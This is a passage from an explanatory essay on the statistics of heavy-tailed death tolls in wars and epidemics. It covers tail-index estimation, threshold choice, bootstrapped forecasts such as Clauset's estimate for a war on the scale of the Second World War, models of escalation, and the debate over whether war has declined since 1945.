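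Death tolls have much heavier tails than rainfall, so the methods might well rank differently for them. In Belzile and Davison's simulations, maximum likelihood for the generalized Pareto distribution performed worse once ξ reached 0.5. They remark that such tails rarely arise in applications, but Clauset's estimate for interstate wars corresponds to a ξ of about 1.9. Belzile and Davison also conclude that there is no correct threshold, because the body of a distribution usually blends into its tail gradually, and this applies to deaths as much as to rain.

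### Recent methods for small samples

A low threshold lets analysts use more of their data but biases the estimate of ξ, and some recent methods try to remove that bias. *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (2026) studies a Hill estimator that subtracts A/(1 − ρ) from the usual estimate, where A measures how far the tail is from its limit at the chosen threshold and ρ describes how quickly that gap closes. *Bias-corrected empirical likelihood-based inference for the tail index under heavy-tailed models* (2026) proposes an estimator that works well over a wider range of thresholds than Hill's. One example in that paper uses the 278 largest of about 2,800 computer file sizes.

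Records of deaths are much smaller than that, and small samples lack the information these corrections need. Belzile and Davison find that estimates of ρ are typically far too noisy to be useful. Methods that fix ρ at a negative value tend to be more stable, although the value may be wrong.

Another approach uses information from outside the record. *Penalized estimation of GEV parameters for extreme quantile regression* (2026) adds a penalty to the likelihood of the generalized extreme value distribution, because plain maximum likelihood performs poorly on small samples. *Robust Parameter Estimation for Snow Load Induced by Annual Maximum Snow Accumulation* (2026) makes the estimates considerably more precise by giving ξ a Bayesian prior, a distribution of plausible values chosen in advance.

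It is hard to say what the prior for deaths should be. The snow study dropped the 6.7% of weather stations where the estimated ξ was at least 0.5 or at most −0.5, treating those fits as unstable or unrealistic. That may be sensible for snow, but a prior for deaths with the same limits would exclude Clauset's estimate for wars and Cirillo and Taleb's for epidemics before anyone had looked at the data.

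### What the plots can show

Analysts often judge a tail by eye before or after fitting it, most commonly on a log-log plot, which shows the share of events at least as large as x against x, with both axes logarithmic. A power law gives a straight line with slope −α. Clear curvature in a large sample is good evidence against a power law. A roughly straight plot is only weak evidence for one, because other distributions can look the same. When Clauset and colleagues drew samples of 100 values from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, all three looked roughly straight.

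The mean-excess plot shows, for a range of thresholds, the average amount by which events above each threshold exceed it. The line is flat for an exponential distribution and rises with slope 1/(α − 1) for a power law with α above 1. If α is 1 or less, the true mean excess is infinite, and Corral objects that the plot then estimates something that does not exist. The right-hand end of the plot is also based on very few events, so Cirillo and Taleb left out three points there.

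A maximum-to-sum plot shows the largest toll so far as a share of all deaths so far. If the mean is finite, this share falls toward zero as events accumulate. For the ten invented events, it ends at 85%. The share can stay high in a limited sample even when the mean is finite, as it did in samples of 72 from Corral's simulated lognormals. Cirillo and Taleb interpret the same pattern in epidemics as a sign of an infinite mean. Whichever distribution is right, a share that stays high shows that the average of the recorded tolls is a poor predictor of future tolls at that sample size.

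The Hill plot shows the estimate of ξ or α for every possible number of events in the tail, and the analyst looks for a stretch where it levels off. Belzile and Davison call finding one notoriously difficult, because the line wanders like a random walk. A steady drift is more informative. If α keeps rising with the threshold, as in the table above, a lognormal is a serious candidate, and Corral sees such a drift in the epidemic data. The sign of ξ on a Hill plot is uninformative, because the estimator averages logarithms that are never negative and so gives a positive ξ even for exponential data.

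### Why passing the test is weak evidence

A p-value above 0.1 in the fourth step of the recipe means only that the real record fits its power law no worse than many simulated power-law records fit theirs. With few events, the simulated records scatter so widely that records drawn from other distributions also pass the test. In Clauset and colleagues' tests, samples of up to 100 values from a lognormal or an exponential had average p-values above 0.1.

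The team then applied the recipe to 24 real datasets that other researchers had suspected of following power laws. The power law passed the goodness-of-fit test for 17 of them, but it fitted convincingly better than all the alternatives for only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. The lognormal remained possible for every dataset except one on internet traffic. One of the datasets covered 115 wars from 1816 to 1980, with deaths measured relative to population as in Newman's table. The power law passed there with a p-value of 0.20, but the lognormal fitted slightly better, by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

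The choice of threshold also biases the comparison. Clauset and colleagues compare the two curves only above the threshold at which the power law fits best. Over a short enough range, a lognormal is almost straight on logarithmic axes, like a power law, and leaving out the smaller events hides its main advantage, which is that it can describe them too. Corral avoids this by giving each curve its own threshold.

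None of this is evidence for the lognormal either. When the test cannot distinguish between the two curves, keeping both is sensible.

### From an uncertain fit to a forecast

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, carried these uncertainties through to a final probability. They estimated the chance that at least one terrorist attack between 1968 and 2007 would kill 2,749 people or more, their figure for the attacks on New York on 11 September 2001. They removed that event from a database of 13,274 deadly attacks and bootstrapped the rest. In each of 10,000 rounds, they picked attacks at random, with repeats allowed, to make a new record of the same length. They then refitted the tail and calculated the chance of an attack that large. Their estimate was the average of these chances.

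With the threshold fixed at 10 deaths, the estimate was 30%, with a 90% interval from 20% to 41%. When the threshold was re-estimated in every round, the estimate rose to 35% and the interval widened to 18% to 67%. In 15% of the rounds the threshold was 4 or 5 deaths, and these fits had heavier tails, with an average α of 1.21 instead of 1.40.

A bootstrap resamples the record to simulate the role of chance in which events happened. In a long record, about 37% of the rounds omit the largest event, so the method automatically repeats the experiment with the ten invented tolls. But it treats every toll as correct. Cirillo and Taleb allowed for errors by randomly changing each epidemic toll by up to 20%, and ξ consistently indicated an infinite mean.

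For the ten invented tolls, independent errors of this size would typically move α by only about 0.02, compared with a sampling error of 0.23. Varying only the tolls therefore leaves out the larger source of uncertainty, so a forecaster should resample the events and vary their tolls in the same round.

Clauset and Woodard averaged the probabilities from all their fits, which is not the same as calculating one probability from the average α. Suppose α is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1. The table compares the average of the exceedance probabilities at those two values with the exceedance probability at their midpoint, 0.75.

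| Size relative to the threshold | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Average of the two | α = 0.75 | Average divided by midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 times | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.0056 | 2.9 |
| 100,000 times | 0.0032 | 0.00001 | 0.0016 | 0.00018 | 8.9 |

Lowering α by 0.25 adds far more to the probability of an extreme event than raising it by 0.25 takes away, and the imbalance grows with the size of the event. A forecaster who uses only the best-fitting α therefore tends to understate the risk of the most extreme events, even if that α is right on average.

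The effect can reverse when the event is likely to happen at least once in a century. That chance cannot exceed 100%, so heavy-tailed fits can raise it only a little, while light-tailed fits can still lower it. Clauset's figure of 43% per century for a war as large as the Second World War is probably a mild case of this.

Averaging over different kinds of curve is more contentious. With the same fixed threshold, Clauset and Woodard got 19% from a stretched exponential, a heavy-tailed curve that eventually falls faster than any power law, and 11% from a lognormal. They reported these alongside the 30% from the power law and declined to combine the three, because the usual methods of averaging can hide the disagreement and produce intervals that are too narrow. A planner who needs a single number could still weight the three equally and get 20%. Averaging over kinds of curve can therefore lower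 an estimate that came from the heaviest tail.

Further out in the tail, the power law can supply most of the average probability even when the forecaster gives it little weight. The first section's invented power law gave a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths or more, and its lognormal gave about 1 in 17,000. With equal weights, the average is about 1 in 1,900. If the power law gets a weight of only 10%, the average is about 1 in 6,500, and the power law accounts for almost two-thirds of it.

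## How often wars begin and how large they become

Richardson claimed in 1944 that wars begin at a constant average rate, and in 1948 that their sizes follow a power law. The 1948 study covered 1820 to 1945 and combined wars between states, civil wars and fighting between communities in one list. For conflicts with more than 1,000 deaths, his curve had an α of about 0.5. Researchers now call the power law for war sizes Richardson's law.

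### Ninety-five wars between states

Clauset tested both claims on the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003, a period that adds nearly 60 years to Richardson's. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between onsets ranged from 0 to 18 years.

If the chance of a new war is the same every year, the gaps between the starts of wars follow a geometric distribution, in which each additional year makes a gap less likely by the same fraction. Clauset fitted this distribution to the gaps of at least one year and found a rate of 0.428 wars a year. This is lower than the 0.52 implied by one war every 1.91 years because the fit leaves out wars that began in the same year as the previous one. The goodness-of-fit test gave a p-value of 0.13, just above the usual threshold of 0.1 for rejecting a fit.

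The sizes of the wars are consistent with a power law, with a higher p-value of 0.78. The fitting method set the threshold at 7,061 battle deaths, and the 51 wars at or above it gave an α of 0.53, with a standard error of 0.07. Below the threshold, the curve bends more than a power law would, and Clauset suggests that smaller wars may arise in a different way.

### The chance of another war as large as the Second World War

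These numbers are enough to calculate a base rate by hand. The Second World War killed about 2,356 times as many people in battle as the threshold of 7,061. Since 2,356^−0.53 is 0.0163, about 1 in 61 of the wars above the threshold should be at least that large. Only 51 of the 95 wars pass the threshold, so the figure for all interstate wars is about 1 in 114. A century has 100/1.91 = 52.4 new wars on average, which gives 0.46 wars of that size per century. The chance of at least one is

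1 − exp(−0.46) = 37%.

The published figure is 43%, with a return period of 161 years, compared with 218 years in this calculation. Clauset averaged over many fits to resampled records, which raises the estimate. If α varies around 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.07, the average chance is 39%, which closes only about a third of the gap.

Moving the centre from 0.53 to 0.51, with the same spread, gives 43% and 161 years, which match the published figures. So the typical refit probably had a slightly heavier tail than the best fit to the real record. That could happen if some refits chose a threshold below 7,061, where the curve is flatter. Clauset and Woodard's refits for terrorist attacks also shifted toward heavier tails when the threshold fell.

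The difference between 37% and 43% is small compared with the effect of uncertainty in α. The chance is 23% if α is one standard error higher (0.60) and 55% if it is one standard error lower (0.46).

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller made a similar calculation for an even larger war, one that kills more than 1% of the world's population in battle, or at least 70 million people. He put the chance of such a war over the next 100 years at about 13%, assuming 50 wars a century, according to Ohio State University's Mershon Center. Clauset's α and onset rate imply about 19%. The two estimates are close, considering that both extend a curve to four times the largest battle toll on record.

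### Two thousand years of conflicts

Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 331 conflicts on their list that killed more than 25,000 people, civilians included. They estimated the shape parameter ξ at 1.50, with a standard error of 0.12. This is four standard errors above 1, and the mean is finite only if ξ is below 1. The fit implies that about 1 in 114 conflicts above the threshold kills 73 million people or more, so the list should contain about three. It contains only the Second World War, but a shortfall at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five.

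They tested the result 100,000 times, each time randomly deleting up to 10% of the conflicts above the threshold. In more than 99% of these shortened lists, ξ stayed well above 1. It fell below 1 only when the deletions removed mostly giant events such as the world wars. In another 100,000 lists, made by resampling the conflicts with replacement, ξ was 1 or less in under 0.5% of cases.

Neither check can correct for wars that nobody recorded. A fit to only the conflicts since 1500, when records are better, is more informative about that problem and gives a ξ of 1.41. If small early wars are missing, the full list should have a heavier tail than the recent one. It does, but by less than one standard error, so missing medieval wars don't seem to be the main reason for the heavy tail.

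The table converts these estimates to α. The last column shows the probability of exceeding ten times a given size, far out in the tail, as a fraction of the probability of exceeding that size.

| Data | Deaths counted | Threshold | Wars in the tail | α | Standard error | Left after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset, 1823–2003 | battle deaths | 7,061 | 51 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 30% |
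| Cirillo and Taleb, 1–2015 | soldiers and civilians | 25,000 | 331 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 22% |
| The same, scaled to the population of 2015 | soldiers and civilians | 145,000 | not given | 0.63 | 0.05 | 23% |
| Cirillo and Taleb, 1500–2015 | soldiers and civilians | 25,000 | not given | 0.71 | not given | 20% |

The difference between 0.53 and 0.67 is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. It could also be real, because one list has only interstate wars and battle deaths, while the other includes civil wars, massacres and some famines. Even this small difference matters for forecasting, because a thousandfold increase in size reduces the probability to 1 in 39 with an α of 0.53 and to 1 in 100 with an α of 0.67.

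### Why wars might have such a tail

Early explanations involved feedback in the international system. Lars-Erik Cederman's *Modeling the size of wars* (2003) compared wars to avalanches in a sandpile, where one more grain usually moves a few others but occasionally brings down a whole slope. *Testing Clausewitz* (Cederman, Warren and Sornette, 2011) connected the severity of wars to nationalism and mass mobilization.

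Another model concerns single attacks and battles within a war. In it, fighters form groups that merge and break apart, and larger groups cause more deaths on average, so deaths per event approximately follow a power law. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) applies this model to two recent wars, but it assumes the power law without testing it against other curves. A heavy tail for single attacks also does not explain a heavy tail for whole wars.

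Clauset and colleagues note in their study of escalation that a war can become large by beginning with intense fighting, lasting a long time or escalating. Duration alone poorly explains the size of civil wars. The conflict between Ethiopia's government and the Oromo Liberation Front had killed about 650 people after 25 years, while the Chinese civil war killed more than a million in battle between 1946 and 1949. Duration matters more in interstate wars, where it accounts for about 45% of the variation in the logarithm of battle deaths.

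To measure escalation, the team divided each year's battle deaths by those of the year before, so a factor of 2 means that deaths doubled. PRIO data for 1946 to 2008 gave 1,415 factors for 188 civil wars but only 97 for 18 interstate wars.

In 44% of the civil-war cases the factor was exactly 1. This is probably an artefact, because PRIO often had only a total for several years and divided it evenly among them. The other factors were close to symmetric, so a tenfold rise was about as likely as a tenfold fall. Rises and falls both had power-law tails with an α of about 1.1 (the paper prints 2.1). In Guatemala's civil war, for example, about 2,000 people died in most years, but the toll jumped to 10,000 a year in the early 1980s before falling back. In Afghanistan it dropped from about 30,000 a year to about 5,000 after Soviet troops left.

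Large civil wars were an exception to the symmetry. Those that killed more than about 500 people in a year tended to be less intense the next year, and the tendency grew stronger as the toll rose. Wars below that level tended to escalate, but mostly because PRIO leaves out years with fewer than 25 deaths, so a small war that shrinks further disappears from the data.

Clauset and colleagues suggest that civil wars limit themselves because they have only one country's population to draw on, and because rebels can't tax and conscript as states can. States can also bring in allies. The few interstate wars in the data did not tend to de-escalate when they were large, which would help explain why the largest interstate wars are so much worse than the largest civil wars. The evidence for this difference is thin, though, because it rests on 97 factors.

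### Simulated wars

The team then tested whether escalation could produce the recorded range of war sizes. For each simulated civil war, they drew a duration and a first-year death toll at random from the historical record. For each further year, they multiplied the toll by a random escalation factor drawn from wars of similar intensity, then added up the yearly tolls. In a second set of simulations, every year was as deadly as the first.

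Only the simulations with escalation matched the whole range of historical war sizes. Those without it produced too few wars with 1,000 to 100,000 battle deaths, but about the right number of very large ones. The team calls the match for very large wars misleading because these simulations leave out the tendency of large civil wars to calm down. Even so, the evidence for escalation in civil wars comes mainly from the middle of the distribution, not from the tail.

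Escalation matters most in the tail of the distribution of interstate war deaths. Simulations without escalation multiplied the death tolls of single-year wars by a random duration, and produced too few large wars. Simulations with escalation used the factors from civil wars but left out the calming tendency. The table compares the versions with the historical record.

| Escalation in the simulated interstate wars | Result |
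|---|---|
| None | too few large wars |
| One factor a year | slightly too few of the very largest |
| Two factors a year | close match |
| Three factors a year | close match |
| One factor a year, but with the longer durations of civil wars | wars too large |
| One factor a year, from a smooth curve without the excess of 1s | close match |

Several versions fit about equally well, so the record can't show how fast interstate wars escalate. In all of them, a large war is as likely to grow as to shrink. They also treat each year's factor as independent of the last, which is not quite right. In civil wars, the first factor averaged 1.25 and the second 0.85, so fighting tended to grow after the first year and subside after the second. The paper that Clauset and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in August 2026 is worded more cautiously than the 2025 preprint. It still describes escalation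 as the main way wars become large, but its abstract calls escalation only "a plausible mechanism" for Richardson's law.

If escalation works like this, nobody can forecast the size of a particular war precisely. Clauset and colleagues simulated civil wars starting in 2025 or 2060. The most likely toll was around 50,000 battle deaths in China or India and around 10,000 in the United States or Nigeria, but in every case most of the probability was spread between 1,000 and 1 million. They set the first-year toll by multiplying each country's population by a death rate drawn at random from past civil wars. This makes wars in populous countries larger by construction, although they found no significant relationship between population and first-year deaths in the historical data.

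Forecasts for real wars also covered a very wide range. The team simulated how conflicts in Turkey, Ethiopia and Myanmar would develop after 2008, the last year of the data. All three had already lasted more than four years, and wars that old have only about a 9% chance of ending in any given year. In some simulations the fighting hardly changed, and in others it escalated sharply.

### Other curves that fit

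Escalation explains why the tail is heavy but doesn't show that it is a power law. A standard likelihood test finds a lognormal as plausible as a power law for the largest wars in both the Correlates of War interstate data and Project Mars. When the distributions are fitted to all the interstate wars, the more flexible generalized gamma fits clearly better than either. That comparison puts the power law at a disadvantage, because it isn't expected to hold for small wars.

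A lognormal that matches the median war (7,900 battle deaths) and the upper quartile (26,625) gives a war about a 1 in 90,000 chance of being as large as the Second World War, compared with 1 in 114 under the power law. Such a curve is very hard to reconcile with a list of 95 wars that includes both world wars. The lognormals that remain plausible are much broader and nearly straight on logarithmic axes over the range of the data. Their probabilities are close to the power law's for wars within that range and lower for wars far beyond it.

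### Whether wars begin independently

The evidence that wars begin at a constant rate is weaker than the evidence for a heavy tail, partly because 95 wars are too few to reveal moderate changes. If 57 had begun in one half of the period and 38 in the other, a test would not quite reject a constant rate at the usual 5% level. Researchers have even disagreed about the direction of change. Gleditsch and Pickering (2014) find that interstate wars are becoming less frequent, disputing Harrison and Wolf's claim that they are becoming more frequent.

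NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026) reports that UCDP counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, twice as many as the year before and the most since its data begin in 1946. This doesn't settle the matter either, because UCDP includes conflicts with as few as 25 deaths a year and counts every active conflict, including those that began in earlier years. The number of new wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths could follow a quite different trend.

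Cirillo and Taleb's list covers a much longer period, and the gaps between its wars vary far more than they would if wars began at random at a constant rate. In that case, the gaps would differ from their mean by about 74% of the mean, on average.

| Conflicts with at least | Average gap | Average deviation from it | Deviation expected at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 deaths | 24 years | 35 years | 17 years |
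| 1 million deaths | 34 years | 48 years | 25 years |
| 5 million deaths | 93 years | 114 years | 68 years |
| 10 million deaths | 133 years | 137 years | 98 years |
| 20 million deaths | 247 years | 261 years | 182 years |

The obvious explanation is that many early conflicts are missing from the data, which leaves long false gaps in the first millennium. Cirillo and Taleb therefore tested for a constant rate only in the years since 1500. Since then, the gaps between conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths have been close to what a constant rate would produce, and the length of one gap was little help in predicting the next.

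Part of this independence comes from how historians define a war. They count the attack on Pearl Harbor and the Battle of France as parts of one war because the two were clearly connected. This merging removes the most obvious clusters, so onsets would look much less independent if campaigns were listed separately.

Clustering is easier to see between pairs of states. In *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval*, Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023) measured 2,369 intervals from the end of one conflict to the start of the next between the same two states. The conflicts included threats and shows of force as well as wars. Between about 250 days and 55 years, the intervals followed a power law with an α of about 0.3. For two states that will clash again within 55 years, this implies that the chance of a new conflict in the next year is about 27% after one year of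 peace and about 7% after ten.

Combining pairs of countries that clash often with pairs that rarely do could produce the same pattern, even if each pair clashed at its own constant rate. Okamoto and colleagues therefore looked separately at the seven pairs with at least 20 intervals between clashes, including India and Pakistan, and the United States and Russia. The intervals were consistent with a power law for all seven pairs. A constant rate would produce an exponential distribution, which was rejected for three pairs but could not be ruled out for the other four.

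Wars can cluster within pairs of states even if the rate for the world as a whole is nearly constant. When many sources each produce an occasional event, the combined timing looks close to random even if each source is irregular. This requires the sources to be mostly independent, and Clauset notes considerable evidence that pairs of states are not, since alliances and geography draw others in. A constant rate is still a reasonable starting point for estimating how many wars will begin worldwide in the coming decades, but a poor one for estimating whether two states that fought last year will fight again.

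## Whether war has declined

If wars have become rarer or smaller, a base rate taken from the past two centuries overstates the danger. The historian John Lewis Gaddis coined the phrase "long peace" in 1986 for the four decades after the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union avoided fighting each other despite an arms race and many crises. He did not mean that the world was peaceful, and he described a series of devastating limited wars in the same decades. Since then, people have used the phrase for at least four claims:

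- Great powers no longer fight each other.
- Fewer wars begin each year.
- The wars that do begin are smaller.
- An average person is less likely to die in one.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. For example, if population grows faster than war deaths, the risk per person falls while the number of deaths rises. The present peace between great powers also has precedents. Spagat and colleagues cite the scholar Azar Gat, who points out that the 19th century had two such periods, both shorter than the present one.

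### Pinker's case and the reply to Taleb

The best-known argument for decline is Pinker's 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, which covers many kinds of violence and reports that all of them have fallen, though not steadily. For war, Pinker relies mostly on the long peace and on what he calls the "new peace" after the Cold War. He describes the Wars of Religion, the French wars around 1800 and the two world wars as terrible peaks, and doesn't claim that European wars shrank smoothly over the centuries.

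Pinker credits five long-run forces with reducing violence: strong states, trade, the growing influence of women, wider sympathy for strangers, and the use of reason. For peace between states, he stresses democracy, trade and international organisations. Death tolls alone can't confirm these causes, but the causes matter to a forecaster because a decline that depends on trade and democracy could reverse if those weakened.

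Taleb called the long peace a statistical illusion. With a tail this heavy, most of the danger comes from wars so rare that several generations may pass without one, which makes a quiet period weak evidence of safety. Pinker had discussed this problem in his book, where he wrote that a war with 100 million deaths is extremely unlikely, but "not astronomically unlikely". He replied to Taleb that he had described a past decline and had not promised that it would last.

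The dispute continued in the magazine *Significance*, where Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat argued that one must directly compare the years before and after 1945 to conclude that nothing changed. Cirillo and Taleb had not made that comparison. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) recounts the exchange.

### Clauset's simulated histories

Clauset compared how often large wars began before and after 1940. He defined a large war as one in the deadliest quarter of his list of interstate wars, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

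To test how unusual the long peace is, Clauset simulated histories in which the distribution of war sizes never changes. Each history kept the real starting years of the 95 wars but gave every war a new size, drawn at random from the 95 recorded sizes with repeats allowed. In total, 62% of these histories contained a period of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, so by this test the long peace is not unusual.

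The 62% figure covers a quiet period anywhere in the record, even one starting in 1823, but the long peace is a claim about the years after the Second World War. If each of the 24 large wars had been equally likely to begin in any year, there would be about a 10% chance that no more than five began between 1940 and 2003. That figure overstates the evidence for the long peace, because people singled out those years after seeing how quiet they were. A fair figure lies between 10% and 62%, so chance remains an adequate explanation.

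The rate of large wars after 1940 was about half the earlier rate, and a 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about one-seventh to one and a third. The data are therefore compatible with no change, but also with a fall of 85%, so Clauset's conclusion that any change cannot have been dramatic seems too strong.

Clauset also extended the simulations past 2003. If large wars kept arriving once every 12.8 years, the pattern would take about 100 more years to become statistically significant. If there were no large wars, it would take only a few decades less. Spagat and van Weezel (2018) object in *On the Decline of War* that this makes the question sound harder to settle than it is. If 100 more peaceful years would be enough to reject the idea that nothing changed, 50 would already be strong evidence against it.

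### Waiting times and escalation

Cirillo and Taleb use a much longer record. In their list, conflicts with more than 5 million deaths are 93 years apart on average, so the time since the Second World War would not be an unusual wait. At a constant rate, 42% of gaps would last at least 80 years. (The comparison is loose, because their list also includes killings by Mao's regime, which came after 1945.)

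Cirillo and Taleb find no trend in the timing of large conflicts over the past 500 years. But a test on a long record can easily miss a recent change. Spagat and van Weezel give the example of a coin that lands heads half the time for 500 flips and 30% of the time for the next 65. The total number of heads would typically be about 1.1 standard deviations below what a fair coin produces, which would not raise suspicion. In the last 65 flips alone, the shortfall would be 3.2 standard deviations. Spagat and van Weezel also say that Cirillo and Taleb have refused to share their data, so nobody else can test it for a break in 1945.

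Braumoeller looked separately at how often conflicts start and how far they escalate. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he found that states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War, but found no long-term decline and no change in the tendency of small wars to become big ones. He estimates that a war with more than 1,000 battle deaths has a 2% chance of becoming as devastating to the combatants as the First World War. He credits international orders, such as the Western liberal order, with keeping peace among their members, but finds that they make war between rival orders more likely.

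Clauset and Braumoeller each fitted power laws to the wars before and after 1945 and could not reject the same exponent for both periods. In Spagat and van Weezel's comparison, the exponent α is 0.54 up to 1945 and 0.55 afterwards. Similar exponents are only partial evidence of continuity, because the exponent determines how much rarer a war with a million deaths is than one with 100,000, but not how many wars reach 100,000. On the same fitted curves, roughly 10% of the earlier wars had 800,000 or more battle deaths, compared with perhaps 5% of the later ones.

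### Studies that find a change

A changepoint study estimates the date of any change from the data. It lists the wars in chronological order, tries splitting the list at different points, and keeps a split if separate distributions before and after it fit the war sizes much better than a single distribution.

In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) applied such a method to the death tolls of 95 interstate wars, without scaling them by population. The data came from Correlates of War, which Clauset also used. They found that the distribution of tolls had probably changed for the better, most likely in 1950. Their model covers wars of all sizes, whereas Clauset counted only large ones, so both results could be right if the change was mainly among smaller wars.

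The date of the change in battle deaths is uncertain. The same group's first analysis pointed to 1965, according to PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) tries to estimate the date more precisely by adding data on how often books use certain words, an idea from Pinker. This works only if vocabulary and battle deaths changed at the same time, which the paper acknowledges is a strong assumption.

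Fagan and colleagues allowed any number of changes and assumed no particular shape for the distribution. Most standard methods failed on simulated power-law data, often by finding changes that weren't there. The team therefore ran its preferred method with two penalties for adding a changepoint, and had high confidence only in dates that both versions found. In the combined Correlates of War data, which include civil and colonial wars, those dates were just before the First World War and just after the Second. Analyses using other datasets and scalings found additional possible changes around the 1830s and in 1994. Wars between non-state groups showed no change.

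The title of the University of York's *Study settles the score on whether the modern world is less violent* (2020) is far stronger than the study's findings justify. The method uses dates only to put the wars in order, so it can't detect a change in how often they begin. The changes near 1910 and 1950 are also equally consistent with an unusually violent half-century and a new era of peace.

There is much better evidence that wars have become less frequent. Spagat and colleagues counted conventional wars in the Project Mars dataset, which has fewer gaps outside Europe than the Correlates of War interstate list. About 1.34 wars a year began between 1800 and 1950. At that rate, 82 would have begun between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the probability of so few wars would be below 1 in 10,000.

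The decline is less clear for larger wars. After 1950, there were 28 wars that killed more than the median of 4,178 soldiers, compared with an expected 40 (p ≈ 0.03). For the largest quarter of wars, Spagat and colleagues found no good evidence of a slowdown unless they scaled by population. Ten wars killed more than 100,000 soldiers between 1800 and 1950, and four did between 1951 and 2011, which is about one every 15 years in both periods.

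Even that comparison depends on the baseline period. The rate is half what it was between 1900 and 1950, when seven of the ten earlier wars began, but double that of the 19th century, when the other three began.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Wars | Deaths scaled by population? | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset | interstate | no | number of large wars | consistent with no change |
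| Nygård and colleagues | interstate | no | sizes of all wars | likeliest change in 1950 |
| Fagan and colleagues | all types | both | sizes of all wars | changes near 1910 and 1950, perhaps the 1830s and 1994 |
| Spagat and van Weezel | all types | yes | share of wars above many sizes | decline from 1950, but not clearly from 1945 |
| van Weezel | all types | both | share of wars above many sizes | likely decline from 1947, only if scaled |
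| Spagat and colleagues | conventional | both | number of wars above many sizes | clear decline, except for large wars if unscaled |

Scaling makes a big difference. van Weezel compared the sizes of wars before and after every year from 1859 to 1970 and calculated the probability of a decline, averaged over a range of sizes. With raw battle deaths, this never rose above 0.37. With deaths divided by world population, it passed 0.66 in 1940 and was highest in 1947. (The raw figure is slightly too pessimistic. One of the nine sizes is the dataset's own minimum, which every war meets by definition, so even odds would give an average of 0.44.)

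Population growth alone could account for most of the scaled result. World population was on average nearly three times larger in 1947–2007 than in 1816–1946. If raw war sizes followed the same power law in both periods, with an α of 0.53, the share of wars that killed any given large fraction of humanity would have fallen by about 40%. For most sizes, van Weezel found that the actual share was about half of what would be expected from the older wars. Whether this is real progress or mostly an effect of population growth depends on whether one expects wars to grow with population. His calculation ignores the number of wars per year, so it measures only part of the risk to an average person.

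The choice of break year matters almost as much. Spagat and van Weezel found that the three largest wars relative to population were the two world wars and the American Civil War. All three came before 1945, but so did 63% of the wars in the dataset, so three randomly placed wars would have a 25% chance of all coming before 1945. Moving the break to 1950 adds the Chinese Civil War and the Korean War to the earlier period, which then contains all eight of the largest wars. If about 65% of wars began before 1950, eight randomly placed wars would have a 3% chance of all falling in that period.

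The choice of 1950 has historical support. Spagat and colleagues cite historians who argue that the great powers learned from the Korean War to fight limited wars and to stop trying to overturn each other's spheres of influence. But a test will naturally find more evidence of decline when the break is moved past two enormous wars, and the p-values don't correct for the search for a good date.

Including civil wars strengthens the evidence by adding data. Filling gaps in the interstate list also strengthens it, because the list makes the past look too peaceful. Of the 20 largest wars that are in Project Mars but missing from the list, half took place in the 19th century and only three after 1950.

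Some researchers divide the number of wars by the number of pairs of states that could fight each other. This rate can fall just because the number of states has grown. If the number of states rose from 50 to 200, the number of pairs would rise from 1,225 to 19,900, and the same number of wars would give a rate per pair 94% lower.

### What the tests could have detected

Failing to find a decline in war is evidence against one only if the test would probably have detected a real decline. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real effect, and for very large wars that probability is very low.

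Suppose that wars above a certain size used to begin once every 25 years on average, and that this rate is known exactly. If the rate has not changed, the expected number in 80 years is 3.2, and the chance of none is exp(−3.2), or 4%. The chance of one or fewer is 17%, so only a period with no such wars would be significant at the 5% level. If the rate had halved, the expected number would be 1.6, and the chance of none would be exp(−1.6), or 20%. The test would therefore miss a halving four times out of five.

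| Average gap between wars of this size before the change | Expected in 80 years with no change | Highest count that would be significant | Chance of detecting a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 16 | 9 | 72% |
| 10 years | 8 | 3 | 43% |
| 25 years | 3.2 | 0 | 20% |
| 50 years | 1.6 | none | 0% |
| 161 years | 0.5 | none | 0% |

The last row uses Clauset's return period for a war as large as the Second World War. Even if such wars had become impossible in 1945, 80 years without one would not be statistically significant evidence of a decline, which would require about 480 years.

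Spagat and colleagues ran a similar analysis of their own tests. For wars above the median size, the tests had less than a 50% chance of detecting a 30% slowdown. They rightly conclude that their failure to find a decline among the largest wars is at most weak evidence that none occurred, though they also have no good evidence of a decline.

A forecaster can still learn a little from the decades without a war as large as the Second World War. If such wars occur on average once every 161 years, the chance of none in 80 years is 61%. At half that rate, it is 78%. A forecaster who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now put 56% on the lower one.

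### The conflicts of 2025 and 2026

None of these datasets extends past 2015, and most end by 2011, so they omit the unusually violent years since. Uppsala University's *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states* reports 65 conflicts in 2025 that involved at least one state, the most in data going back to 1946. Eight of them were between states, up from two in 2023. Thirteen of the 65 caused at least 1,000 battle-related deaths that year, the most since 1992.

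Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, breaks down the UCDP figures:

| Type of violence | Deaths in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Conflicts involving a state | about 153,000 |
| Conflicts between non-state groups | about 14,500 |
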